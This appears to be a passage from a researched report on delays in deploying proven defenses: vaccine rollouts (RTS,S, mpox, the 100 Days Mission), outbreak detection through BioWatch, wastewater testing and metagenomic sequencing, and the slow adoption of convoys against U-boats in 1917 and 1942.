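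Some of the delay came from the countries themselves. After Gavi opened applications for a vaccine, the median country waited 2.2 years to apply. Introducing the vaccine took another 1.6 years, and countries that reached their target coverage took a further 1.4 years to do so. Funding could again become a larger obstacle. Gavi's programs immunized a record 73 million children in 2025, but it has not met its fundraising target for 2026 to 2030, according to allAfrica's *Vaccines Deliver Over U.S.$30 Billion in Economic Benefits for Lower-Income Countries* (2026).

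### RTS,S: from trial results to routine use

RTS,S was the first malaria vaccine to complete a large trial successfully.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | Researchers publish the final phase 3 results |
| July 2015 | European regulators give a favorable opinion |
| January 2016 | The WHO calls for a pilot program before wider use |
| April 2019 | The pilot starts in Malawi and Ghana; Kenya joins in September |
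| October 2021 | The WHO recommends the vaccine for children at risk |
| January 2024 | Cameroon starts the first routine program outside the pilot countries |

The WHO had good reasons to ask for a pilot. In the trial, four doses had prevented only about 36% of malaria cases over four years, and nobody knew whether parents would bring children to clinics for all four. There had also been more meningitis among vaccinated children and more deaths among vaccinated girls. In the pilot, researchers found no sign that the vaccine caused either, and deaths from all causes except injury fell by 13% among children old enough to get it.

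Routine use outside the pilot countries began almost nine years after the final results. The first four of those years went largely into raising money, choosing pilot countries and preparing them. The pilot then ran for two and a half years before the WHO recommended the vaccine. The last two and a quarter years went into funding and supply, because the manufacturer, GSK, had only 18 million doses to allocate for 2023 to 2025. A second, cheaper vaccine called R21 then eased the shortage. allAfrica's *Who, Unicef Warn Funding Gap Could Reverse Immunisation Gains in Poorer Countries* reports that 25 African countries were giving malaria vaccines routinely by July 2026.

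### Mpox: a vaccine already in stock

The mpox emergency of 2024 shows how long distribution can take when a vaccine already exists. US regulators had approved one, MVA-BN, in 2019, and American health departments began giving it within weeks of mpox reaching the country in 2022. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, where people had caught mpox for decades, still had no vaccination program.

| Date in 2024 | Step |
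|---|---|
| June | Congo's regulator authorizes the vaccine |
| August 14 | The WHO declares an international emergency |
| September 5 | The first 99,000 or so doses arrive in Congo, donated by the European Union |
| September 13 | The WHO grants its own approval |
| October 5 | Vaccination starts in the eastern city of Goma |

The first doses arrived 22 days after the declaration, and vaccination began 30 days after they arrived. Gavi and UNICEF normally need WHO approval before they buy a vaccine, but the WHO didn't invite manufacturers to apply until August 2024, five years after the US approved MVA-BN. The vaccine could cost up to $100 a dose, so Congo depended on donations from countries that had stocks. Health workers then needed training, a plan for whom to vaccinate, and freezers in a region at war. More than half of Congo's cases were in children, but regulators had cleared MVA-BN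 only for adults. Japan promised a different vaccine that children could take, but it had not arrived when vaccination began.

The lag was 52 days from the emergency declaration and five years from the 2019 approval. For most of those five years, nobody with the money to buy doses for Congo treated the disease there as urgent.

### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission. GloPID-R (2026), a network of research funders, describes the mission's goal as having tests, treatments and vaccines "developed, tested and made available within 100 days" of a new pandemic threat. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took 343 days from the virus's genetic sequence to authorization.

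The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's latest *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) finds that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Treatments are furthest behind. Research funding fell again in fiscal 2024, and in 2025 the United States closed programs for new COVID-19 vaccines and antiviral drugs. According to the report, nine African drug regulators now meet a high WHO standard, but systems for acting quickly in an outbreak remain under-tested.

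The 100-day clock leaves out the time before anyone identifies the threat. It also stops before most people are vaccinated, so it largely excludes mass production, allocation, delivery and people's willingness to be vaccinated. If Moderna's vaccine had taken 100 days and every later step had taken as long as it did, half of Americans would have been vaccinated after 331 days instead of 574. Low-income countries would also have saved up to 243 days, but that is only 17% of the period in the first table, and they were still far from having half their people vaccinated when that period ended.

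Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that having a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days would have prevented 8.3 million more deaths by the end of 2021. Better manufacturing and health systems would have prevented 5.7 million more without a faster vaccine, and 11 million more with one. Faster development is therefore very valuable even if delivery stays slow.

The secretariat expects AI to speed up vaccine discovery and design. That could help a lot with diseases that still lack a good vaccine design, but even instant design would have saved only three days for Moderna's vaccine. Better designs also don't make people more willing to be vaccinated. Richard Hatchett, the head of CEPI, which funds vaccine development, warned that anti-vaccine sentiment could reduce uptake in the next pandemic, according to Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026).

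### Safety and the cost of delay

Trials identify vaccines that work less well than their early results suggested. The German company CureVac also made an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19. Its early results were encouraging, but it prevented only 48% of cases in phase 3, and CureVac abandoned it. Without that trial, governments might have given millions of people a much weaker vaccine than the alternatives.

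Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. US regulators licensed a rotavirus vaccine in 1998, and its maker withdrew it in 1999 because it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly one in 10,000 vaccinated babies. According to Brooks and colleagues, no leading regulator approved another rotavirus vaccine until 2006, after each new vaccine had gone through trials with more than 60,000 babies.

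Withdrawal made sense in the United States, where rotavirus rarely killed, but the balance of benefit and risk was different in poor countries. Suppose one child in 300 there dies of rotavirus, close to estimates from that time, and the vaccine prevents half of those deaths. Vaccinating 10,000 children would save about 17 lives and cause about one obstruction, which surgeons can often treat. Even so, few governments would have wanted to give their children a vaccine that Americans had rejected, and a scandal could have reduced trust in other vaccines.

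Delay has also led to many deaths. The Imperial College group estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population against COVID-19 by the end of 2021. For malaria, modelers estimate that RTS,S saves about one life for every 200 children vaccinated. GSK's 18 million doses were enough to vaccinate 4.5 million children over three years, which would save about 7,500 lives a year. At that level of supply, using the vaccine during the four years between the trial results and the pilot would have saved roughly 30,000 lives. The safety concerns justify the time researchers spent watching vaccinated children in the pilot, but they do less to justify the four years before it, when the WHO was not yet collecting the evidence it had asked for.

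## BioWatch, wastewater testing and metagenomic sequencing: systems that watch for outbreaks

The 100 days in the 100 Days Mission begin when someone identifies a threat, and by then an outbreak may be weeks old. Health agencies try to shorten that delay by testing air and sewage for pathogens. BioWatch, a US program, tests city air for a few agents that a terrorist might release. Wastewater programs test sewage for known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also find a pathogen nobody has seen before. An alarm protects people only if officials respond to it, for example by handing out antibiotics or starting a vaccination campaign.

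### BioWatch: a day of air on a filter

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The new Department of Homeland Security started BioWatch in 2003 to detect a cloud of anthrax or a similar agent early enough to treat people before they fell ill.

A BioWatch collector draws air through a filter. A technician picks up the filter every day, and a laboratory tests it with PCR, a method that copies a chosen piece of DNA until there is enough to detect. GAO's *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch* (2021) gives the longest time for each step:

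| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Collecting air on the filter | Up to 24 |
| Taking the filter to the laboratory | Up to 4 |
| Testing | Up to 8 |
| Total | Up to 36 |

The result can be ready in about 12 hours if an attack comes just before the technician's visit, but it takes about 36 hours if the attack comes just after, because the filter stays in place for another day. Inhaled anthrax usually takes days to cause symptoms, so even the slower warning could save many lives if antibiotics followed quickly.

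BioWatch has about 600 collectors, most of them outdoors, in more than 30 areas. It tests for six agents, two of which are so closely related that the program treats them as one. It would miss an attack with any other agent, and it could easily miss an attack inside a building that has no collector.

BioWatch reported 149 false positives between 2003 and 2014, according to WFDD's *US bioterrorism detection program unreliable, report finds*. That is about one a month. Some came from harmless relatives of the target germs that live naturally in the environment. The error rate per test was low. If technicians collected 600 filters every day, a monthly false alarm would mean one error in about 18,000 filters. (The network was smaller at first, so the real rate was probably somewhat higher.)

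Even a low error rate causes trouble when real attacks are so rare. If BioWatch caught one real attack every 20 years, then at 12 false alarms a year, officials would get 240 false alarms for each true one, and any given alarm would have about a 0.4% chance of being real. Evacuating a city on those odds would be unreasonable. Up to 2012, at least, local officials had never responded to a BioWatch alarm by evacuating people or giving out emergency medicine, and they were right each time. But if they also waited for more evidence during a real attack, they would lose some of the time BioWatch is supposed to save.

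### Three attempts to replace BioWatch

| Project | What DHS wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 3 (from 2003) | A machine that collects and tests air by itself, with results in under 6 hours | DHS canceled it in April 2014 |
| Biodetection Technology Enhancement | Small improvements using existing technology | DHS canceled it in September 2018 |
| Biological Detection for the 21st Century, or BD21 (from 2019) | Sensors that watch the air continuously, with software to spot anything unusual | DHS put it on hold |

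Generation 3 would have removed the daily trip to collect the filter, which causes most of the delay. But the Los Angeles Times (2012), citing a GAO audit, reported that DHS officials had "established a course" toward buying it before they defined what it was for. That audit, GAO's *DHS Should Reevaluate Mission Need and Alternatives* (2012), led DHS to order a new comparison of the alternatives. The comparison did not show enough benefit to justify the cost, so DHS canceled the project after 11 years. The cancellation avoided most of the expense, since GAO found that about $5.7 billion of the $5.8 billion DHS had estimated for the project through 2028 was still unspent in 2012.

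GAO's *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015) advised DHS to find out what the existing system could detect before trying to improve it. DHS agreed but went ahead with a demonstration of the smaller upgrade. Three years later, it concluded that no available technology offered a cost-effective improvement.

BD21 had a harder technical problem because its sensors react to biological material in general, and pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals like those of a dangerous germ. DHS hoped that machine-learning software could learn each place's normal background and flag departures from it, but nobody had built such software for a civilian city. According to Defense Daily, the first version would still have relied on people collecting samples by hand, so that DHS could compare the software's results with the laboratory's. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch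 Replacement Program on Hold* reports that the department's management then paused BD21 until it had assessed what the program could do.

### Why a weak system stayed in place

DHS deployed BioWatch quickly by adapting air monitors built for other purposes. A 2011 National Academies report, which GAO cites, found that the department had not tested the system enough beforehand. In 2003, two years after the anthrax letters, a rushed system was easier to justify than having no system. DHS made a more lasting mistake afterward by not setting performance requirements, so it had no way to judge whether to keep, improve or close the program.

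The missing requirements also made a replacement harder to justify. A new detector that caught 80% of releases would be a large improvement if the old system caught 30%, but hardly worth billions of dollars if it already caught 75%. DHS didn't know which figure was closer to the old system's actual detection rate. It later sponsored workshops and laboratory assessments, but GAO eventually closed its 2015 recommendation as not implemented.

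In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, Mauroni (2026) blames Congress as well. He writes that lawmakers deliberately held back DHS's attempts to expand the system. He also writes that a contractor's improved version cost more and that DHS lacked the means to test it properly. Closing BioWatch is politically risky, he says, because officials would be blamed if an attack followed, while nobody is blamed for running a mediocre program for another year. He still thinks critics pay too much attention to air detectors, which are only one part of preparing for an attack.

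BioWatch is still adding sites in 2026. DHS's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026) offered about $10 million in grants for 20 local programs. The grants cover only part of the cost of BioWatch, which was roughly $80 million a year in the mid-2010s. In July, St. Charles County, Missouri, approved at least three collectors. Technicians there will pick up filters every day and send them by courier to the state laboratory, much as technicians did in 2003.

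The DHS office that ran BioWatch no longer exists, and other parts of the department have taken over its work, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026). The White House's 2027 budget proposal would house that work in a separate office inside CISA and continue to fund BioWatch, AFCEA reports. DHS's research branch plans "large investments" in detection and is testing about 16 technologies in the New York subway, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). None of these technologies has replaced BioWatch's filters.

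### Sewage: from the treatment plant to a public map

People infected with many viruses shed genetic material from them into the sewer, whether or not they see a doctor. The US National Wastewater Surveillance System, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), turns that material into weekly figures:

1. A machine at a treatment plant usually takes small amounts of sewage over several hours and mixes them into one sample.
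2. A laboratory concentrates the sample, extracts the genetic material and tests it with PCR. Most laboratories now use a digital version that splits the sample into thousands of tiny parts and counts how many contain the virus.
3. Many laboratories also measure a harmless pepper virus that people excrete after eating, as a check on the test.
4. The laboratory or health department uploads the result, ideally by Wednesday for the week before.
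5. CDC staff check the data on Thursday and then publish it, for some viruses as an activity level such as "low" or "high".

*Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median time from taking a sample to uploading the result fell from 14 days in 2022 to 7 days in 2023 and 2024. The 2022 figure is inflated because new members were uploading old results. Collecting and testing took 2 to 3 of the 7 days, and another 4 passed between the test and the upload.

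Better laboratory machines would therefore remove less than half the delay. Most health departments still uploaded data by hand, and only ten had an automated connection by the end of 2024. Shipping also adds time. In North Carolina, plants sample twice a week but ship once a week, according to NCDHHS's *NCWMN Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

### How wastewater testing reached almost half the country in two years

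| Date | Sites | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 295 | 12% |
| End of 2022 | Over 1,500 | 47% |
| 2024 | 1,871 | 45% |
| June 2026 | About 1,300 | About 42% (144 million people) |

The counting rules may not have been identical, but nearly all the growth clearly came in the first two years. Congress paid for it with emergency COVID-19 money. One sample from a big treatment plant covers hundreds of thousands of people, and none of them has to make an appointment. At the end of 2022, about 8% of the country's treatment plants covered 47% of its people.

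Extending the network further would be much slower, because the people not yet covered are spread across thousands of small plants, and homes with septic tanks don't send their waste to a plant. Metropolitan counties make up 39% of US counties but about 60% of those in the network. States also differ in how much testing they want to do. California had 80 sites reporting in June 2026, while Louisiana and Mississippi each had fewer than five, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026).

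Adding a disease to the wastewater testing network is far quicker than building the network. When bird flu spread among US dairy cattle in 2024, the number of sites testing for the H5 type of influenza rose from 25 to 551 within a year. The samples, couriers and computer systems were already in place, so laboratories mainly needed a new PCR test.

### When a sewage alarm led to action

In 2022, a British polio program repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage, although no doctor had diagnosed a case of paralysis there. In August the government offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine. Waiting for a case of paralysis could have let the virus spread further, because most people who catch polio have no symptoms but can still pass it on.

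In New York that same year, doctors first found a paralyzed patient, and sewage testing then showed how far the virus had spread. David Larsen, an epidemiologist who works with the state, told The Sick Times that health officials would not have known this otherwise.

Measles is harder to miss, but sewage tests can still find it early. Researchers in Cook County, Illinois, traced one wastewater signal to a single patient. The Gentle Light's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease monitoring* describes studies in Colorado and Oregon. In one, the sewage signal came days before a diagnosis, and in the other it came about ten weeks before. The ten-week lead also means that the virus was in the sewage all that time before any doctor confirmed a case. The benefit depends on when the laboratory reported the result and whether anyone then looked for patients.

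Sewage testing gives early warning of new COVID-19 variants, but officials can do less with that warning. Marc Johnson, a virologist at the University of Missouri, says that by the time anyone found the variant BA.3.2 in a US patient, sewage tests had detected it in about 20 states. Early detection gives vaccine makers and hospitals more time to prepare, but nobody could have contained the variant at that stage.

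The weekly reports are least useful for early warning of ordinary waves of flu and COVID-19. If virus levels in sewage start to rise seven days before emergency rooms fill up, a seven-day reporting delay means the public learns of the rise just as the patients arrive. The figures still show whether a wave is growing, and some people with chronic illnesses use them to decide when to schedule medical appointments.

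CDC's choice of categories affects that use. Truthout's *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections* (2026) reports that the agency raised its threshold for "high" COVID-19 activity by more than 75% between 2024 and 2026. Under the old thresholds, at least 37 states would have been in a higher category in late November 2026. Anyone who acts only when the map shows "high" will now act later. The article is openly critical of CDC, which has given technical reasons for the change. There are also fewer people to respond to alarms, as CDC's workforce had shrunk by about 28% by May 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System*.

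### A network built with temporary money

The emergency money that built the network quickly has now run out. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) wrote in April 2026 that CDC had spent more than $500 million of it and had nothing left to run the national program after September 30. Two months earlier, Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) gave a more hopeful account because Congress had just passed a spending law. An ASM official later told The Sick Times that the program was getting "a patchwork of funding" and had no budget line of its own, which probably explains why the two accounts differ.

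For fiscal 2027, the administration proposed giving the wastewater testing network $25 million a year instead of $125 million, according to the Maxwell School's *Larsen Speaks to Newsweek About Funding Cuts* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology asked Congress for at least $120 million, or about 83 cents for each person the network covers. Congress had not decided by the end of October, and a temporary law was funding the government until December 11, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

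The network kept running after October 1, and CDC was still publishing its maps in late November. States had saved some of their earlier grants. Ohio told The Sick Times that it had enough money to continue until July 2029, while Massachusetts and Utah had enough until July 2027. The first sites at risk were the 100 or more that the company Verily tested directly for CDC, mostly in places where the state's own program is weak. CDC planned to extend its contract with Verily to mid-September and then seek a new one.

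England tested sewage for COVID-19 from roughly three-quarters of its population but stopped in 2022. In the United States, sewage testing has no permanent budget, even though public health agencies can point to better results from it than from BioWatch. BioWatch has received federal money for 23 years, although DHS never established how well it works.

### Metagenomic sequencing: finding what nobody is looking for

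A PCR test needs a short piece of DNA designed to match its target, so it can't find a virus that nobody has described. In metagenomic sequencing, a machine reads millions or billions of short fragments of whatever genetic material is in the sample, and software compares them with known genomes. Sequencing may reveal an unknown virus because it partly resembles a known one, or because the same unfamiliar sequence becomes more common each week. Software can also look for fragments that join genes from two different organisms, a possible sign of genetic engineering.

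In early January 2020, Chinese scientists used metagenomic sequencing on fluid from a patient's lungs to identify the new coronavirus that causes COVID-19. But the patient was already in the hospital. Monitoring sewage with the same method could give a warning before doctors notice anything unusual.

Metagenomic sequencing is an expensive way to look for a virus in sewage, because it reads all the genetic material in a sample, and nearly all of that comes from bacteria and other harmless sources. PCR copies only its target. A team led by Simon Grimm of the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a US project to detect new pathogens, compared sequencing data from four sewage studies with local infection rates. They estimated that when 1% of people catch SARS-CoV-2 in a week, between 0.38 and 240 of every billion reads come from the virus, depending on the study.

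Suppose a laboratory wants 100 fragments of the virus, enough to study an unfamiliar sequence with some confidence. The number of reads it needs is

100 ÷ (the virus's share of all reads).

If 240 of every billion reads come from the virus, the laboratory needs about 420 million reads (100 ÷ 0.00000024) to expect 100 from the virus. If a tenth as many people are infected, the virus's share should also fall to about a tenth, so the laboratory needs about ten times as many reads.

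| New infections in a week | Reads needed, most favorable study | Reads needed, least favorable study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of people | 420 million | 260 billion |
| 0.1% of people | 4.2 billion | 2.6 trillion |

At an assumed round price of $1,000 per billion reads, sequencing one sample costs $420 in the cheapest case and $2.6 million in the most expensive. The roughly 600-fold gap between the studies matters more than the tenfold difference in infections. Grimm's team suspects that differences in sewer systems and laboratory methods cause much of that gap, so better sample preparation could save more money than cheaper sequencing would.

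A laboratory that needs to find only one fragment of the virus can sequence much less. If it sequences enough to expect three fragments on average, it has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 1% incidence, this takes only 12.5 million reads in the favorable case. One fragment may be enough to recognize a known virus, but it reveals little about an unknown one. Laboratories can also use probes to pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. Grimm's team estimated that this would cut the cost of detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 more than twentyfold, but probes can miss viruses that differ too much from those they were designed for.

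The table also shows what an earlier warning costs. In a city of a million people, 0.1% is 1,000 new infections a week. If infections double every week, they take a little over three weeks to grow from 0.1% to 1%. In the favorable case, a laboratory would pay about $3,800 more per sample for three weeks of extra warning, which is cheap as long as officials use the time, since otherwise the money is wasted.

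### Pilots in the United States and the United Kingdom

The largest US effort is CASPER, a network led by the Nucleic Acid Observatory and several university laboratories. According to SecureBio, its nonprofit parent, the observatory is now called SecureBio Detection. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples that the network collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. The observatory reported that in October 2025 it was processing samples from twenty cities and producing billions of reads a week. Lungfish (2026), a university project that shares its work with CASPER, reports more than twenty wastewater sites, some of which CASPER also counts.

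A network of this size that sequenced 10 billion reads a week from 20 sites would get 500 million from each. In the favorable case, each site's reads would include about 120 fragments of a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at 1% weekly incidence and 12 at 0.1%. In the unfavorable case, most sites' reads would include none, even at 1%.

SecureBio's *Data* describes the organization's work as comparing methods and "piloting a biosurveillance system", and CASPER is not a permanent national program. DHS is at an even earlier stage. In September 2026 it announced up to $999,990 in prizes for AI that can identify biological threats in metagenomic data and explain its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (2026). Such software could shorten the analysis, but it can only detect a virus in places where people collect samples.

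The most advanced work in the United Kingdom uses samples from patients. Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, sequences samples from people with severe lung infections, and in December 2024 the government announced plans to extend the method to as many as 30 NHS sites. A consortium called mSCAPE, led by the UK Health Security Agency, is working out how to combine this hospital data for national surveillance. Hospital sequencing finds an outbreak later than sewage sequencing might, because someone has to be seriously ill first. But the results are easier to act on, because a doctor can use them to choose the patient's treatment.

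When a laboratory finds an unfamiliar virus in sewage, health officials have no patient to treat and no proof that the virus harms people. They would first need a PCR test for the new sequence and more samples to see whether the virus was spreading, and would then have to find an infected person. If the laboratory finds measles instead, they can start offering an existing vaccine the same day.

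## Convoys and radar: proven defenses in wartime

The British Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, knew in April 1917 that German submarines (U-boats) threatened Britain. They were sinking British merchant ships faster than ever, and the Admiralty's professional head, Admiral John Jellicoe, warned that month that Britain could lose the war through starvation. The navy already protected its battle fleet and troopships by sailing them in escorted groups, or convoys, but it had spent months resisting convoys for merchant ships.

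### Why ships are safer in a group

A convoy is a group of merchant ships that sail with warships to protect them. Jellicoe (1917, *First Sea Lord Admiral Sir John R. Jellicoe*) outlined a convoy plan in a telegram to the British admiral in North America. A cruiser would accompany about 20 merchant ships across the Atlantic. Destroyers would meet them west of Ireland and take them through the dangerous waters to port.

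The ocean is so large that a group of ships is hardly easier to find than one ship. Suppose a submarine can spot a ship from 10 miles away. A lone ship is then visible across a strip of sea 20 miles wide, and 20 ships on separate routes are visible across strips totaling 400 miles. Twenty ships sailing together in a block two miles wide are visible across only 22 miles.

If 20 ships sail separately and each has a 10% chance of meeting a submarine that sinks it, two are lost on average. A convoy of the same 20 ships has about an 11% chance of meeting a submarine. Even if the submarine sank three ships each time, the average loss would be only about a third of a ship.

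Escorts also work better in a convoy, because a submarine has to come near them to attack the ships. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, U-boats often gave away their rough positions by radio. These positions were too vague for patrols to hunt the U-boats down, but accurate enough to steer a convoy around them.

### The Admiralty's objections

Ministers raised the idea of merchant convoys with the navy on November 2, 1916, and the admirals present rejected it. In February 1917 Maurice Hankey, the senior official serving the War Cabinet, wrote a paper answering their objections. The official history, *Naval Operations, Volume 5, April 1917 to November 1918* (Newbolt, 1931), reprints the paper.

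| Objection | Hankey's answer |
|---|---|
| A convoy is a huge target and needs about one escort for every ship | Move the patrol boats from the shipping routes to the convoys |
| Merchant crews can't hold their places in a formation | Naval officers can train them, as the war has taught harder skills to less suitable people |
| Every ship must slow down to match the slowest | Group ships by speed and leave out the fastest |
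| A whole convoy arriving at once will crowd the port | Imports are falling, and mobile labor battalions can help unload |

Merchant captains as well as admirals raised the objection about crews. Jellicoe invited a group of captains to the Admiralty, and they all told him that they could not keep formation and would rather sail alone. U.S. neutrality, which lasted until April 6, was another obstacle because convoys from North America needed somewhere to assemble.

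The shortage of escorts was the most serious difficulty. About 279 destroyers were in home waters, but the main fleet, the Dover Strait and other commands claimed most of them. Jellicoe thought he could spare about 20 for the outer approaches and 20 to 30 older ones for the English Channel.

The Admiralty also overestimated how many ships needed protection. To discourage the enemy, its published weekly return counted every call by small coastal vessels, which brought the total to about 2,500 voyages in each direction. In early 1917 Commander R. G. Henderson, working with the Ministry of Shipping, found that only 120 to 140 ocean-going ships arrived each week, and about as many left. With 20 ships per convoy, 2,500 weekly arrivals would need 125 convoys, while 130 would need six or seven.

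The same return made the losses look small. Hansard's *HC Deb 02 April 1917 vol 92 c914* (1917), the record of a parliamentary answer, confirms that the return counted the sailings of all nations but only British losses. April's 169 sinkings were about 0.8% of some 21,000 arrivals and departures, but the loss rate among ships that crossed oceans was far higher.

### Shipping losses before and after convoys

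Admiral Alexander Duff, who led the Admiralty's antisubmarine division, recommended a general convoy system on April 26, and Jellicoe approved it the next day. The first convoys sailed in May.

| 1917 | British merchant ships sunk | Tons sunk | Ships in Atlantic convoys | Lost from those convoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 105 | 313,486 | | |
| March | 127 | 353,478 | | |
| April | 169 | 545,282 | | |
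| May | 122 | 352,289 | 28 | 0 |
| June | 122 | 417,925 | 60 | 0 |
| July | 99 | 364,858 | 266 | 3 |
| August | 91 | 329,810 | 666 | 10 |
| September | 78 | 196,212 | 1,075 | 7 |
| October | 86 | 276,132 | 1,040 | 14 |
| November | 64 | 173,560 | 948 | 18 |
| December | 85 | 253,087 | 1,007 | 11 |

The figures for sinkings come from an official history by Archibald Hurd, quoted in *British merchant shipping losses 1917*, a forum discussion started by Turner (2007). They include ships lost to mines and surface raiders as well as to submarines. The convoy figures, which include foreign ships, come from *Appendix A Convoy System*, part of the statistical tables in Newbolt's history. By the end of the war, Atlantic convoys had protected 17,082 sailings and lost 167 ships, just under 1%. Of those ships, 44 were no longer with their convoy when they were lost. Each ship made several voyages, so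 the loss was about 4% of the ships themselves, according to the tables.

Duff told the prime minister, David Lloyd George, that he could lose three ships from every convoy and be no worse off than before. For a convoy of 20, that suggests an earlier loss rate of about 15%.

Convoys don't explain the whole drop in sinkings, since American destroyers were also arriving and the navy was adding other defenses. The enemy also kept sinking ships outside the convoy system. In December, at least 74 of the 85 British ships sunk were not in Atlantic convoys.

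Convoys could still suffer heavy losses. When the navy considered convoys to Scandinavia in April 1917, two admirals warned that the Germans would eventually attack them with surface warships. German warships destroyed most of one such convoy in October and all the merchant ships in another in December.

### What caused the British delay

Jellicoe approved convoys six months after the ministers suggested them. In the last three of those months, Britain lost 401 merchant ships to enemy action, most of them to U-boats. Regular convoys in both directions took about four more months to set up.

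The Admiralty delayed partly because it did not know how few ocean voyages there were and wrongly believed that a larger group was easier to attack. Better evidence came from the coal trade with France. In February the navy had begun sending coal ships across the Channel in loose groups with a few armed trawlers, because the French insisted. These groups lost five of 2,583 ships in March and April, and Duff cited that result when he changed his mind.

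The navy was also short of destroyers. Henderson's corrected figures still implied a need for 70 or more, about 40 more than the navy could provide at once. Jellicoe later argued in his memoir, reviewed in The Spectator (1920), that convoys would have come much sooner if he had had more destroyers. But the navy had hardly any more of them in late April than in January. By then its estimate of the need had fallen, America had promised help, losses were rising, and the navy had accepted that it could build the system up gradually, an option it could have considered earlier.

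Historians disagree about how much of the Admiralty's delay was plain refusal. Lloyd George later took credit for forcing it to adopt convoys by announcing a visit for April 30. Newbolt points out that Jellicoe approved the plan three days before the visit, though Newbolt also describes months of pressure from ministers. According to an editor's note to Jellicoe's telegram, just a day earlier Jellicoe had called more patrols the only solution. The Admiralty had certainly accepted a weak case against convoys for too long. A January pamphlet advised against them wherever submarines might attack, and nobody tested that advice until convoys in the coal trade happened to do so.

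### The American coast in 1942

When U-boats reached the American coast in January 1942, the United States could draw on Britain's experience from both world wars. The US Navy had also helped escort Atlantic convoys since the previous September. The Army Air Forces' history, *The AAF in the Battle of the Atlantic*, describes the U-boats' arrival as predictable. Yet American coastal ships still sailed "in peacetime fashion", according to the British official account, *The Campaign in American Waters*.

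The first sinking came on January 12, but regular coastal convoys between Norfolk, Virginia, and Key West, Florida, did not begin until May 14, 122 days later. In the meantime, the navy tried to patrol the long coastal route. At night, the lights of coastal towns showed U-boats the outlines of passing ships. Sea History (1993) reports that U-boats had sunk 190 ships, totaling over a million tons, by the time the authorities ordered the towns to black out their lights in April.

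Convoys reduced losses at once where the navy ran them, but the U-boats moved elsewhere. The US Navy analysis *Heavy Sinkings on East Coast of United States* shows that shipping losses in the command covering most of the East Coast fell from over 150,000 tons in March to 23,000 in May. In the Gulf of Mexico and nearby waters, which had no convoys yet, about four U-boats sank 41 ships in May.

The analysis also compares lone and convoyed ships across the whole American zone, which included the Caribbean and much of the western Atlantic. About 600 ships were at sea there at any one time.

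| 1942 | January–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ships in convoy | 40% | 80% |
| Lone ships sunk per month | 20% | 33% |
| Convoyed ships sunk per month | 4% | 6% |
| U-boats in the zone | 30 | 50 |
| Ships sunk per U-boat per month | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Sailing became more dangerous both in convoy and alone, but total losses fell from about 81 ships a month to about 70 because so many ships had switched to convoys, which were safer. If each of the 30 U-boats had sunk only 1.4 ships a month from the start, the zone would have lost about 42 ships a month instead of 81. This estimate probably overstates how many ships early convoys could have saved, since later convoys had more escorts and aircraft. The comparison also makes convoys look slightly more effective than they were, because U-boats avoided them while easier targets were available.

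In August the navy announced that it had lost five of the 2,000 ships convoyed along the Atlantic coast since May 14 (Papers Past, *Only Five Sunk from 2000 Escorted Ships*). The later analysis, which covers all US coastal convoys, puts losses at about 12 of 1,800 ships a month, a higher rate but still under 1% per trip. The German commander, Karl Dönitz, called off the East Coast offensive on July 19, according to HistoryNet.

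### Admiral King's defense

In June 1942 Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US fleet, told General George Marshall, the head of the army, that escorting ships was the only method with any promise of success. King accepted convoys in principle, but he argued that a weakly escorted convoy was worse than none because it gathered targets for the enemy without protecting them.

*The Development of United States Navy Convoy Escort Doctrine*, a thesis based on the navy's own records, traces the argument to battles in the North Atlantic, where groups of U-boats had attacked convoys. The navy concluded that escorts had to be strong enough to go after the attackers. It did not have enough ships to do that on the coast as well, because it had sent destroyers to the Pacific, the transatlantic convoys and Britain. In the whole American zone, it had 68 vessels for antisubmarine work in April and 134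 in July.

Off the American coast, though, U-boats usually hunted alone, and they kept away from escorts because even minor damage might stop them from getting home. A few small warships could therefore have deterred many attacks. The Canadian publication Legion Magazine argues that the convoy system mattered more than the quality of its escorts, and that King's distrust of the British kept him from learning this from them.

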